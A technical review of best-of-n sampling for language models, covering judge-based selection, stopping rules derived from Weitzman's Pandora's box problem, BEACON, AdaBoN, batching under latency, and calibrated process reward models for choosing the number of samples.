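Even small judges can choose well among short programs if they have the right training. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained judges with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 19,484 Java programs, using unit tests to label each program as correct or incorrect. They measured a judge's confidence as the probability of its verdict token. For the three best judges, precision rose with the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, Llama-3.2 3B was right in more than 80% of its "correct" verdicts and about 90% of its "incorrect" verdicts. It left 25% of the programs without a verdict,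 compared with 21% for Gemma-3 4B and 7% for Qwen2.5 Coder 3B.

In the selection test, the Qwen judge chose the program it rated most likely to be correct from 2, 5 or 10 candidates. The table gives the share of tasks for which the chosen program passed the tests. The last column gives the share for a single program from the largest model in the generator's family.

| Generator | One program | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Larger model |
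|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.6% | 37.4% | 42.6% | 44.7% | 42.9% |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2% | 42.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36.1% | 44.3% | 49.5% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 20.0% | 26.2% | 35.4% | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 41.9% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% | 54.3% |

A random choice among ten programs did about as well as a single program, so the gains must come from the judge's ability to rank programs for the same task. Gemma gained the least, which Crupi and colleagues attribute to its repeatedly writing the same program. Going from five candidates to ten doubled the work and added between 0.9 and 5.2 points. Adding a second or third judge made little difference. The conditions were favourable because the judge had trained on programs by the same five generators for other tasks from the same benchmarks.

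### Why more candidates can lower quality

More candidates helped every generator in that study, up to ten. With an imperfect judge, the gains may not continue past ten, because the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one that the judge overrates.

Overrating alone doesn't make quality fall. Suppose scores and true quality are normally distributed, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. With four candidates, the highest score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, and that candidate's quality is on average 0.28 above. With 100 candidates, the figures are 2.51 and 0.68, so the score overstates quality by more, but quality is still higher than with four.

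Quality falls when the judge gives some of its highest scores to wrong answers. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers to a prompt are correct, 38% are wrong and score below the correct ones, and 2% are wrong but score above all the others. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability $0.98^n - 0.38^n$.

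| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a correct answer | 60% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 72% | 52% |

Drawing more candidates for the same prompt leaves precision at its ceiling if the judge only accepts or rejects them, but can push precision far lower if the judge ranks them. The developer would not see this drop in the scores, because the highest score never falls as candidates are added.

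*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies the effect in a model simple enough to solve. The generator's answers are numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to the number it treats as correct. As more answers are drawn, the highest-scoring one approaches that number, whether or not it is actually correct.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and the generator's answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A single draw has an expected squared error of 4. If the judge's target is 11, two draws reduce the error to 2.0, and many draws reduce it to 1. If the target is 13, two draws reduce the error to 3.7, but many draws raise it to 9. More draws therefore always help when the target is close to the right answer, but a finite number is best when the target is far enough away.

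Their judge picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, and a "temperature" sets how strongly it favours them. Favouring them less strongly can be better when the judge is poor, because the judge's mistakes then have less effect on the selection. In experiments with real language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they also found a best number of samples and a best temperature. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) likewise concludes that best-of-n can be suboptimal with an imperfect reward model, and proposes a more pessimistic selection method.

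### Choosing n from logged answers

The judge's scores can't show where quality peaks, so the developer needs outcome data. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems from three small models. With an older reward model as the judge, the average score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

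Their method estimates this accuracy curve from logs that contain one answer per prompt and its outcome, such as a user's rating. The developer draws some fresh answers to each prompt and has the judge score them, but doesn't have to label them. If a share $F$ of answers to the same prompt score below the logged one, and there are no ties, best-of-n returns such an answer

$$w = nF^{\,n-1}$$

times as often as a single draw does. For $n = 4$, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of $4 \times 0.9^3 = 2.9$, and one in the middle has a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the logged outcomes estimates the quality of best-of-4. The same logs work for every other n.

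For large n, nearly all the weight falls on a few top-scoring answers, so the estimate becomes noisy. The full method reduces the noise by also predicting the outcomes of the fresh answers, and it uses the weighted logged outcomes to correct errors in those predictions. On simulated data, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time for both n = 8 and n = 256, but the intervals were almost nine times as wide for n = 256. Using the predictions without the correction gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value.

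Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n. The first picks the n with the highest estimated quality, though that estimate may be highest by luck. The second computes a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single answer, adjusted for comparing several values of n. It picks the n with the highest bound, or a single answer if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance that this choice is worse than a single answer is at most the error level the developer sets, such as 5%.

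With the generator Qwen3.5-4B and the older reward model, always using 256 candidates often did worse than using a single answer. Both rules did much better, and the one with the confidence bound made fewer harmful choices. Neither rule accounts for the compute that extra candidates require, and both choose the same number of candidates for every prompt.

### What an absolute threshold responds to

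With a judge like Landesberg's, a stopping threshold adapts to the prompt but does little to distinguish among candidates for the same prompt. If scores are normally distributed and 74% of their variance lies between prompts, the scores of two candidates for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.74. If half of all candidates pass the threshold, then after one rejection the next candidate for that prompt passes only 23% of the time. The loop therefore uses much of its sampling budget on prompts with low scores.

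There may be more to gain on low-scoring prompts. When the top candidates were tied, the best one was on average 0.12 better than the judge's choice if the prompt's average score was below 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 0.05 better if it was above 0.9. But the judge had failed to pick those better candidates out of four, so giving it more candidates may help little.

A developer can test whether the judge distinguishes between candidates for the same prompt by using a few labelled candidates per prompt. The developer runs the loop on the stored candidates, then shuffles the judge's scores among the candidates for each prompt and runs it again. The average number of draws stays the same, but each accepted answer is now a random one for its prompt. If accuracy hardly falls, the judge's scores are only distinguishing between prompts, and the system could return the first answer and skip the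 other draws. Scoring candidates relative to their prompt's average score would remove the effect of the prompt, but the loop can't estimate that average until it has drawn several candidates.

Raising the threshold can also make a loop less safe. It helps only if the judge's highest scores are also its most reliable. In the example with the impressive wrong answers, a threshold that all the correct answers pass gives a precision of 60/62, or 97%, which is better than best-of-n with any n. If the developer raises the threshold above the scores of the correct answers, only the impressive wrong ones pass.

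## Weighing the next sample against its cost

The right stopping threshold depends on the cost of another sample and how much that sample is likely to improve the best score. Economists solved a general version of this problem in the 1970s, and several recent methods adapt their solution to best-of-n sampling.

### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher called Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each containing a reward. She knows the probability distribution of every reward but has to pay to open a box and see what it holds. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found. In best-of-n sampling, opening a box means drawing a candidate and having the judge score it, and the price of opening it is the combined cost of both steps.

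If all candidates come from one generator and answer the same prompt, the boxes are identical and the only question is when to stop. Let $X$ be the score of the next candidate and $c$ the cost of drawing it. When the best score so far is $z$, the next draw improves it by $X - z$ if $X$ is larger and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement shrinks as $z$ rises, so at one value of $z$ it equals the cost:

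$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z, 0)] = c.$$

This $z$ is the reservation value, and the optimal policy is to stop once the best score so far reaches it. Looking one draw ahead is enough because the best score never falls, so if the next draw isn't worth its cost now, no later draw will be.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.02, a new score beats $z$ with probability $1-z$, and then by $(1-z)/2$ on average, so the expected improvement is $(1-z)^2/2$. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives a stopping threshold of $z = 0.8$. One draw in five reaches 0.8, so the loop makes five draws on average, at a total cost of 0.10. The score it accepts averages 0.90, which leaves a net value of 0.80. With a fixed number of draws, the best of $n$ scores averages $n/(n+1)$ and the draws cost $0.02n$, so the net value is at most 0.737, at $n = 6$.

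The net value always equals the reservation value $z$, because the accepted score exceeds $z$ by the cost of the draws on average. Fixed best-of-n needs nine draws to reach an average score of 0.90, while the loop needs five. Jacobson and colleagues show that, with uniform scores, the loop matches best-of-n with $(n+1)/2$ draws on average, so the saving approaches half as $n$ grows but never reaches it. The same limit applies to any continuous scores when each is replaced by its percentile among the generator's answers to the prompt, because those percentiles are uniform.

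The reservation value depends only on the upper end of the score distribution, so rare excellent answers matter a lot, but how bad the bad answers are doesn't affect when to stop. For exponentially distributed scores with mean $\mu$, Kalayci and colleagues derive a reservation value of $\mu\ln(\mu/c)$. With the same mean of 0.5 and cost of 0.02 as in the uniform example, the threshold is 1.61 and the loop makes 25 draws on average instead of five.

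Weitzman also considers the case where a box holds either a reward $R$, with probability $p$, or nothing. The reservation value $z$ is then $R - c/p$. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a perfect checker recognises it, and each draw costs 0.02. If the generator is right 5% of the time, $z$ is 0.6, and the loop should keep drawing until it succeeds, which takes 20 draws on average. If the generator is right 1% of the time, $z$ is −1, and the loop shouldn't start. When $p$ is known, there is no reason to give up after some failures, because a failure doesn't change the odds for the next draw.

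When $p$ is unknown, each failure is evidence that the prompt is hard. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, the next draw after $k$ failures succeeds with probability $1/(k+2)$. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the loop should stop after 48 failures.

Weitzman's main result is that when boxes differ, Pandora should first open the one with the highest reservation value, which may not be the one with the highest expected profit. In a simplified version of his example, without delays or interest, one technology costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Another costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The safe technology has the higher expected profit, 62.5 against 28, but the risky one has the higher reservation value, 140 against 70, so it should come first. If it fails, the safe one is still available. *Online Pandora's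 Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) treats different language models as the boxes.

Weitzman listed several things the theory leaves out, including learning about the distributions during the search and opening several boxes at once. Both matter for language models, because nobody knows in advance how a generator's answers to a new prompt will score, and a server can easily produce many answers in parallel.

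### Learning the threshold from the scores

Kalayci and colleagues give an algorithm for when the score distribution is unknown. After each draw, it uses the scores so far to compute an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, and it stops once the best score exceeds that bound. The bound tends to start too high and fall as scores accumulate, so the algorithm is more likely to draw too many candidates than too few.

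They prove that for exponential scores, if the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with knowing the distribution is at most about the mean score of one draw, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is loose for small problems. In the exponential example, the mean is 0.5 and the net value is only 1.61.

A cost also needs a unit, and raw rewards have different scales on different prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each reward $v$ with a benchmark $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of rewards for the same prompt:

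$$A(v) = \min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\; 1\right\}.$$

The fraction without the 2 is the probability that a person would prefer this answer to a benchmark answer, according to the formula used to train reward models. Doubling it gives an answer with the same reward as the benchmark a value of 1. An answer whose reward is 0.2 lower gets 0.90, and one whose reward is 1 lower gets 0.54. The paper describes $A$ as the chance that a user accepts the answer, but $A$ is only a rescaled reward, and the experiments involved no users.

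The practical algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw and score a minimum number of candidates.
2. Take the exponential of each reward and fit an exponential distribution to the upper half of the results.
3. From the fit, estimate the benchmark and an upper bound on the reservation value.
4. Stop if the best candidate's $A$ reaches the bound. Otherwise draw another candidate and return to step 2.

Kalayci and colleagues used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, and 100 from HH-RLHF. They paired each prompt with each of four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and each of two reward models, which made 1,600 combinations. For each combination, they stored 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders.

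When both methods averaged the same number of draws for a prompt, the adaptive method found the higher reward in just over 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, with ties counting half. With very small budgets, the two were about equal. The adaptive method's win rate exceeded 54% only with budgets of more than 100 draws, whereas a typical application might use about eight.

Another version of the algorithm does not use costs and stops once the best candidate's $A$ reaches a target. At targets of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than fixed best-of-n with the same average $A$. The reduction was about 10% at a target of 0.70 and 30% at 0.90. It shrank again as the target approached 1, because the algorithm then often used its whole budget.

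Kalayci and colleagues chose the fixed n separately for each prompt in this comparison, so the saving comes only from stopping after a lucky draw, not from moving draws from easy prompts to hard ones. The saving could well be larger compared with using a single n for all prompts, as most developers would.

### Updating beliefs after every draw

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, use Bayesian updating instead of confidence bounds. Their system, also called BEACON, assumes that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread are unknown. It starts without any information about either, so it needs three draws before it can make a forecast. After each draw it updates three numbers: the best reward $z_k$, the mean $\mu_k$ of its forecast for the next reward, and the forecast's spread $\sigma_k$, which includes the uncertainty about the distribution itself.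 It then measures how far the best reward lies above the forecast's mean, in units of the spread: $s_k = (z_k-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$. With $k$ draws made out of a maximum of $n$, BEACON draws again as long as

$$\sigma_k\, h_{n,k}(s_k) > c.$$

The index $h$ is the highest cost per draw, in units of the spread, at which continuing is still worthwhile. It accounts for the remaining draws and the information they would give BEACON. Because $h$ depends only on $n$, $k$ and $s_k$, Wan and colleagues compute a table of its values once and reuse it for every prompt.

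If the first three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, BEACON's forecast for the next one has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.15. Another draw would raise the best reward by 0.46 on average. At the recommended cost of 0.1, BEACON keeps sampling. If the first three are 2.99, 3.00 and 3.01, the expected improvement is about 0.005, and it stops. The best reward is almost the same in both cases, so the different decisions come from the spread.

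BEACON therefore stops early when the answers get similar rewards, whether high or low. Wan and colleagues list uniformly low quality as one of the usual reasons for stopping. Stopping avoids wasted compute if the generator can't do better, but the system then returns a poor answer after only a few draws. The rule would also work badly with the judge in Landesberg's experiments, which gave both candidates the same score in two thirds of same-prompt pairs. If three answers got identical scores, BEACON would calculate no benefit from a fourth draw, even if the answers differed greatly in quality.

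With a normal distribution, one terrible answer also widens the estimated spread and encourages more draws, although the lower end of the distribution shouldn't affect the decision. BEACON corrects for this by replacing any reward below the 1st percentile of its forecast with the current mean. Kalayci and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting only the upper half of the rewards.

Wan and colleagues tested BEACON with a maximum of 32 draws, using Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the reward model. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME24 and AMC23) and the win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

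| Task and generator | One answer | Best of 32 | BEACON | BEACON's average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Mathematics, Grok-3-mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
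| AlpacaEval, Grok-3-mini | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

BEACON used 51% to 88% fewer draws than best-of-32 and lost between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. These savings look much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but they are measured against an easier baseline. Most of the benefit of best-of-32 comes from the early draws, so a smaller fixed n would also have saved many draws and lost little. Wan and colleagues also compared BEACON with fixed best-of-n at the same average number of draws, and BEACON had higher accuracy and reward, which is better evidence that the stopping rule itself helps.

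Setting $c$ takes some care because BEACON measures cost in reward points, and reward models use very different scales. Jacobson and colleagues found that the typical spread of rewards for a single prompt was between 0.63 and 0.97 for two common reward models and below 0.01 for a third, ArmoRM. With ArmoRM's raw scores, a cost of 0.1 per draw would be more than ten times the spread, and BEACON would almost always stop after the first three draws. A developer who can't say what a reward point is worth can choose $c$ to fit a sampling budget instead. LAND, a method Jacobson and colleagues describe, sets the cost so that the average number of draws meets a target.

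### Dividing a budget between prompts

A developer with a fixed budget and several prompts doesn't need to put a price on a draw, because the improvement it would bring on one prompt can be compared with the improvement it would bring on another. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) illustrates this with 50 draws and two prompts, where each draw succeeds with probability 0.95 on one prompt and 0.05 on the other. Splitting the draws evenly solves 1.72 prompts on average. Making ten draws on each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises this to 1.87.

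AdaBoN first draws the same number of candidates for every prompt and estimates each prompt's reward distribution by smoothing the observed rewards. It then assigns each remaining draw to the prompt whose best reward it is expected to improve most. This greedy method is optimal if the estimates are right, because each additional draw on a prompt is expected to add less than the one before. AdaBoN assigns all of these draws before generating any of them, so it needs only two rounds of generation.

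In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and an average of 120 draws per prompt. AdaBoN made 90 draws on every prompt and divided the other 150 among them. Raman and colleagues compared the sum of the best rewards in a batch with the sum from an even split. For twelve combinations of generator and reward model, AdaBoN's median win rate over 50 batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, with ties counting half. AdaBoN roughly matched an even split that had a 20% larger budget. Its win rate rose with batch size, by as much as 0.15 from three prompts to 20.

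The gains are modest partly because AdaBoN uses three quarters of the budget to find out where draws are useful. Adding up raw rewards also favours prompts on which the reward model uses a wide scale. An improvement of 2 points on one prompt may mean less to a user than 0.5 on another, but AdaBoN gives the draw to the first. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt. Their win rate still depends on sums across prompts, so it doesn't test whether the draws go to the prompts where they help users most.

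AdaBoN is also not a stopping rule, because it always uses the whole budget. With a single prompt, it cannot reassign the remaining draws to other prompts. Jacobson and colleagues point out that in this case it becomes ordinary best-of-n with twice the waiting time.

### What waiting costs

Weitzman's policy makes one draw at a time, and a user has to wait for each. In the uniform example, the policy makes five draws on average, while a server can generate all six candidates of the best fixed batch at once. Suppose each round of waiting costs 0.02, as much as generating one candidate, and a round takes the same time for any number of candidates. Each draw under the policy then costs 0.04, and the policy's reservation value and net value both fall to 0.717. The fixed batch needs only one round, so its net value falls from 0.737 to 0.717, and the policy no longer has an advantage over it.

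Drawing in small batches is better than either. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed cost for every batch to Weitzman's problem. The paper proves that if the searcher can draw from the same sources repeatedly, the best policy is to repeat the batch with the highest reservation value until a result exceeds that value. In the uniform example, the best batch has three candidates and a reservation value of 0.748, and the search takes 1.7 rounds and 5.2 draws on average. Finding the best batch can be computationally intractable when the sources differ, but with a single generator a developer only has to compare batch sizes.

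BEACON can also draw samples in batches. With Llama-3.2 on mathematics problems, batches of four made it 2.3 times as fast as single draws, and the average number of draws rose only from 15.8 to 17.2. Batches of eight made it 2.85 times as fast, with 19.4 draws and 65% more memory. Accuracy rose slightly with batch size, probably because with larger batches BEACON makes more draws before it can stop.

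Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches, on the grounds that more would make users wait too long. Their method measures how long the first batch takes and uses this to predict the waiting time for another, since a busy server will probably still be busy a few seconds later. It converts rewards to percentiles, so the expected improvement has a simple formula. If the best answer so far is at percentile $u$, written as a number from 0 to 1, then $N$ more draws improve it by

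$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

on average. Suppose $u$ is 0.9, a draw costs 0.002 and a second of waiting also costs 0.002. If the waiting time doesn't depend on the batch size, the best second batch has 15 candidates. It brings an expected improvement of 0.049 and costs 0.030 to generate, which leaves 0.019 for waiting. The system should therefore draw the second batch only if it expects it to take less than about 9.5 seconds.

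The system has to estimate $u$ from the first batch. A direct estimate tends to be too high, which makes the system stop too soon. A small model trained on other prompts corrects the estimate.

The tests used simulated waiting times and stored rewards from the same four generators that Kalayci and colleagues used. With no penalty for waiting, the method needed 10.1% fewer draws than best-of-40 to reach the same average percentile. It would have needed 25.0% fewer if it had known each $u$ exactly, and an ideal loop that drew one sample at a time from a known distribution would have needed 48.75% fewer. The limit of two batches therefore removes much of the theoretical saving, and having to estimate the distribution removes more than half of the rest.

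The next table shows the savings compared with best-of-40 for the full method and for a version that assumes an average waiting time for every request. Both figures include waiting time, converted into draws.

| Time to generate a batch | One second of waiting costs as much as | Assuming average waiting time | Using the measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all sizes | 10 draws | −0.3% | 0.5% |
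| Same for all sizes | 100 draws | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grows partly with size | 10 draws | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Grows partly with size | 100 draws | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to size | 10 draws | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Proportional to size | 100 draws | 9.9% | 28.2% |

If the server can generate a large batch as quickly as a small one, adaptive stopping saves almost nothing, and a developer might as well use ordinary best-of-n. The savings are substantial only when waiting time falls in proportion to the number of draws, as on a full server that has to work through the candidates in turn. Jacobson and colleagues expect most servers to fall between these extremes, where the saving was 2.6%. Even this may be optimistic, because waiting times in the simulations varied widely and the first batch's time predicted the second's as well as possible. The case for adaptive stopping is therefore strongest for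 work that nobody is waiting for, such as generating training data overnight.

Jacobson and colleagues mention that when the stopping rule takes server load into account, users who send a request at a busy time get fewer draws, and so a worse answer on average, for reasons unrelated to the request.

### Optimal for the score

In all of these methods, $X$ is the reward model's score, so the guarantees apply to that score and not to whether the answer is correct. Wan and colleagues state that BEACON's optimality depends on accurate reward signals, and Jacobson and colleagues state that their method inherits any bias in the reward model.

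With an inaccurate reward model, the optimal policy can be harmful. In the earlier example with impressive wrong answers, suppose 60% of the generator's answers are correct and score 1, 38% are wrong and score 0, and 2% are wrong but score 2. If a draw costs 0.05, the reservation value is 0.95, and the loop stops at the first answer that is either correct or impressive, which is correct 97% of the time. If the cost falls to 0.01, the reservation value rises to 1.5. The loop then rejects every correct answer and makes 50 draws on average until it finds an impressive wrong one, even though this policy maximises the expected score minus cost.

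Real reward models are rarely this bad, but when each draw takes less compute, the threshold moves towards the scores where errors are most harmful. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the common pattern in which best-of-n performance first rises and then falls as n grows.

Drawing more candidates doesn't reveal the reward model's errors. BEACON's uncertainty is about the next candidate's score, and it shrinks with every draw. After 30 draws, BEACON can forecast the next score quite accurately, even if the reward model has misjudged all 30 answers. The calculation doesn't account for the chance that the reward model is wrong.

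Most of the experiments share this limitation. Kalayci and colleagues, Raman and colleagues, and Jacobson and colleagues measured only the reward or its percentile. Wan and colleagues also checked mathematical answers, where the reward model clearly helped, raising accuracy well above that of a single answer with all three generators. Their results support using such a rule for mathematics with a good reward model, but they don't show that the other methods can make their savings without reducing correctness.

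A high percentile does not indicate that an answer is correct, since even the best of 40 wrong answers has an average percentile of about 0.98. Jacobson and colleagues note that when a reward model measures correctness, a developer who wants to maximise accuracy should use its output directly rather than convert it to a percentile.

Weitzman's rule can trade accuracy against cost if the judge's confidence is calibrated among candidates for the same prompt. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a draw costs 0.02, and a judge gives a confidence of 0.95 to 30% of the candidates and 0.40 to the rest. The reservation value, above which the loop stops, is 0.88, so the loop rejects every candidate with 0.40 and keeps drawing until it gets one with 0.95. After a rejection, this costs another 0.067 on average, much less than the apparent improvement of 0.55. But if the candidates with 0.95 are correct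 only 45% of the time, and those with 0.40 are correct 40% of the time, the true improvement is 0.05, which is less than the cost of the extra draws.

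## Using calibrated success estimates to set the number of samples

A developer who knew the chance $p$ that a single draw is correct could choose the number of draws in advance and generate them all at once, without a stopping loop. For the chance of at least one correct draw, $1-(1-p)^n$, to reach a target $C$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, that means 7 draws at $p = 0.5$ and 44 at $p = 0.1$.

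Overestimating $p$ does more harm than underestimating it. If the estimate is 0.5 but the true value is 0.1, the system draws seven samples, which include a correct answer only 52% of the time. If the estimate is 0.1 but the true value is 0.5, it draws 44 samples when seven would have been enough, which wastes compute but doesn't lower the chance of drawing a correct answer.

### Why process reward models overestimate success

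In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimate $p$ with a process reward model (PRM). They interpret its score at each step of a solution as the probability that the generator will reach a correct answer from there. They choose $n$ for a new problem using the score for the question alone, before the generator writes anything.

These scores are usually too high. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

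$$r - p_{\text{new}} = (r - p_{\text{train}}) + (p_{\text{train}} - p_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $p_{\text{train}}$ is the success rate of the generator that produced its training data, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the success rate of the current generator. The first part is prediction error, which grows on unfamiliar problems. The second is positive whenever the current generator is weaker, and the PRM can't correct for it because its input doesn't identify the generator that will continue the solution.

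Park and colleagues' main PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, greatly overestimated the chance of success on 60 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. With R1-Qwen-7B as the generator, its ECE was 0.51, and overestimates accounted for 97% of its Brier score.

Calibrating on the wrong mix of problems can have a similar effect. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated on answers to problems of mixed difficulty assigned an average probability of 0.28 to answers to hard problems, although only 17% of those answers were correct. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.89. If both averages applied to a problem, the formula would give 15 draws instead of 25, and the chance of drawing at least one correct answer would be 94% instead of 99%. The paper recommends recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

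### Quantile regression on sampled continuations

Park and colleagues correct the PRM separately for each generator:

1. The generator writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. After each step of each solution, it writes eight new continuations.
3. The share of continuations that end correctly serves as an estimate of $p$ at that step.
4. The PRM, with a new output layer, learns to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of this share.

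Temperature scaling and similar corrections apply one adjustment to all scores, so they work only if the PRM's errors all go in the same direction. They did poorly on AIME. Fine-tuning lets the correction depend on the problem and the position of the step. It reduced the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07, and for the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 from 0.28 to 0.09.

For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat r$ and an observed share $\tilde p$, the training loss is

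$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

Setting $\beta = 0.1$ penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the best prediction is the value that the observed share falls below 10% of the time.

Using the average success rate would give harder problems too few draws. Suppose a group of problems get similar PRM scores, but the generator is right 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is 0.5, which gives only seven draws per problem. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which gives 44 draws per problem, enough for the harder half, but the easier half needs only two.

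Park and colleagues prove that if the number of samples isn't capped, the chance of success is at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ bounds the chance that the estimate of $p$ is still too high. With $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, the lower bound is 89%. The proof assumes that the system always recognises a correct answer and that the new problems resemble the calibration problems, but AIME problems don't resemble them.

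The labels also make the rule more cautious than it looks. If $p$ is 0.2, there is a 17% chance that all eight continuations fail, so the 10% quantile of the observed share is zero. Even with a PRM that predicted this quantile perfectly, the rule would use the whole budget on such a problem, even though 21 draws would be enough.

### Accuracy and budget with and without calibration

The experiments used $C = 0.99$ and a cap of 64 draws. The rule reaches that cap whenever the estimate of $p$ is below about 0.07. The calibrated PRM set the number of draws, and the original PRM picked the best answer. The last two columns of the table give accuracy and then the share of the 64-draw budget used.

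| Problems and generator | One answer | Best of 64 | Uncalibrated estimate | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% / 1.6% | 46.2% / 63.8% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% / 1.6% | 62.2% / 36.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% / 1.6% | 75.4% / 24.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% / 1.6% | 83.7% / 23.4% |
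| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% / 1.6% | 80.4% / 34.4% |
| MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% / 1.6% | 85.7% / 31.3% |
| AIME, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% / 2.0% | 1.7% / 100% |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.7% / 2.0% | 3.3% / 96.9% |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% / 2.0% | 15.2% / 93.7% |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% / 2.0% | 18.9% / 91.0% |
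| AIME, R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 8.4% / 2.0% | 12.2% / 96.6% |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% / 2.0% | 18.0% / 96.4% |

Without calibration, the rule made barely more than one draw per problem, so it was only as accurate as a single answer. The formula gives one draw only if the estimate is at least 0.99, which means the PRM scored nearly every MATH-500 question that high. This is probably because a PRM lowers its score when it detects an error in a step, and a question without a solution contains no steps.

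With calibration, the rule used 23% to 64% of the budget on MATH-500 and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points compared with best-of-64. It drew about four times as many samples on the hardest problems as on the easiest. On AIME it saved almost none of the budget, because it assigns the maximum number of samples to problems the generator is unlikely to solve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system could decline to answer such problems or pass them to a stronger model.

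The AIME accuracies are too noisy to compare closely, since each problem is worth 1.7 points. With Llama-3.2-1B, the calibrated rule used all 64 samples on every problem but still scored differently from best-of-64, so the two results must come from different sampled answers or different ways of selecting among them.

As with BEACON, a smaller fixed $n$ might have achieved much of the saving on MATH-500. Results with another PRM, Math-Shepherd, suggest this. Its uncalibrated scores led to an average of 5.5 draws per problem. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was then 84.4%, compared with 83.5% for the calibrated rule, which used slightly more draws. For Llama-3.2-1B, the calibrated rule raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3% but used more than seven times as many draws.

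### A correct draw must still be recognised

The target in these experiments was a 99% chance that at least one draw would be correct, but accuracy on MATH-500 was 46% to 86%. The cap explains part of the difference, and selection errors explain the rest.

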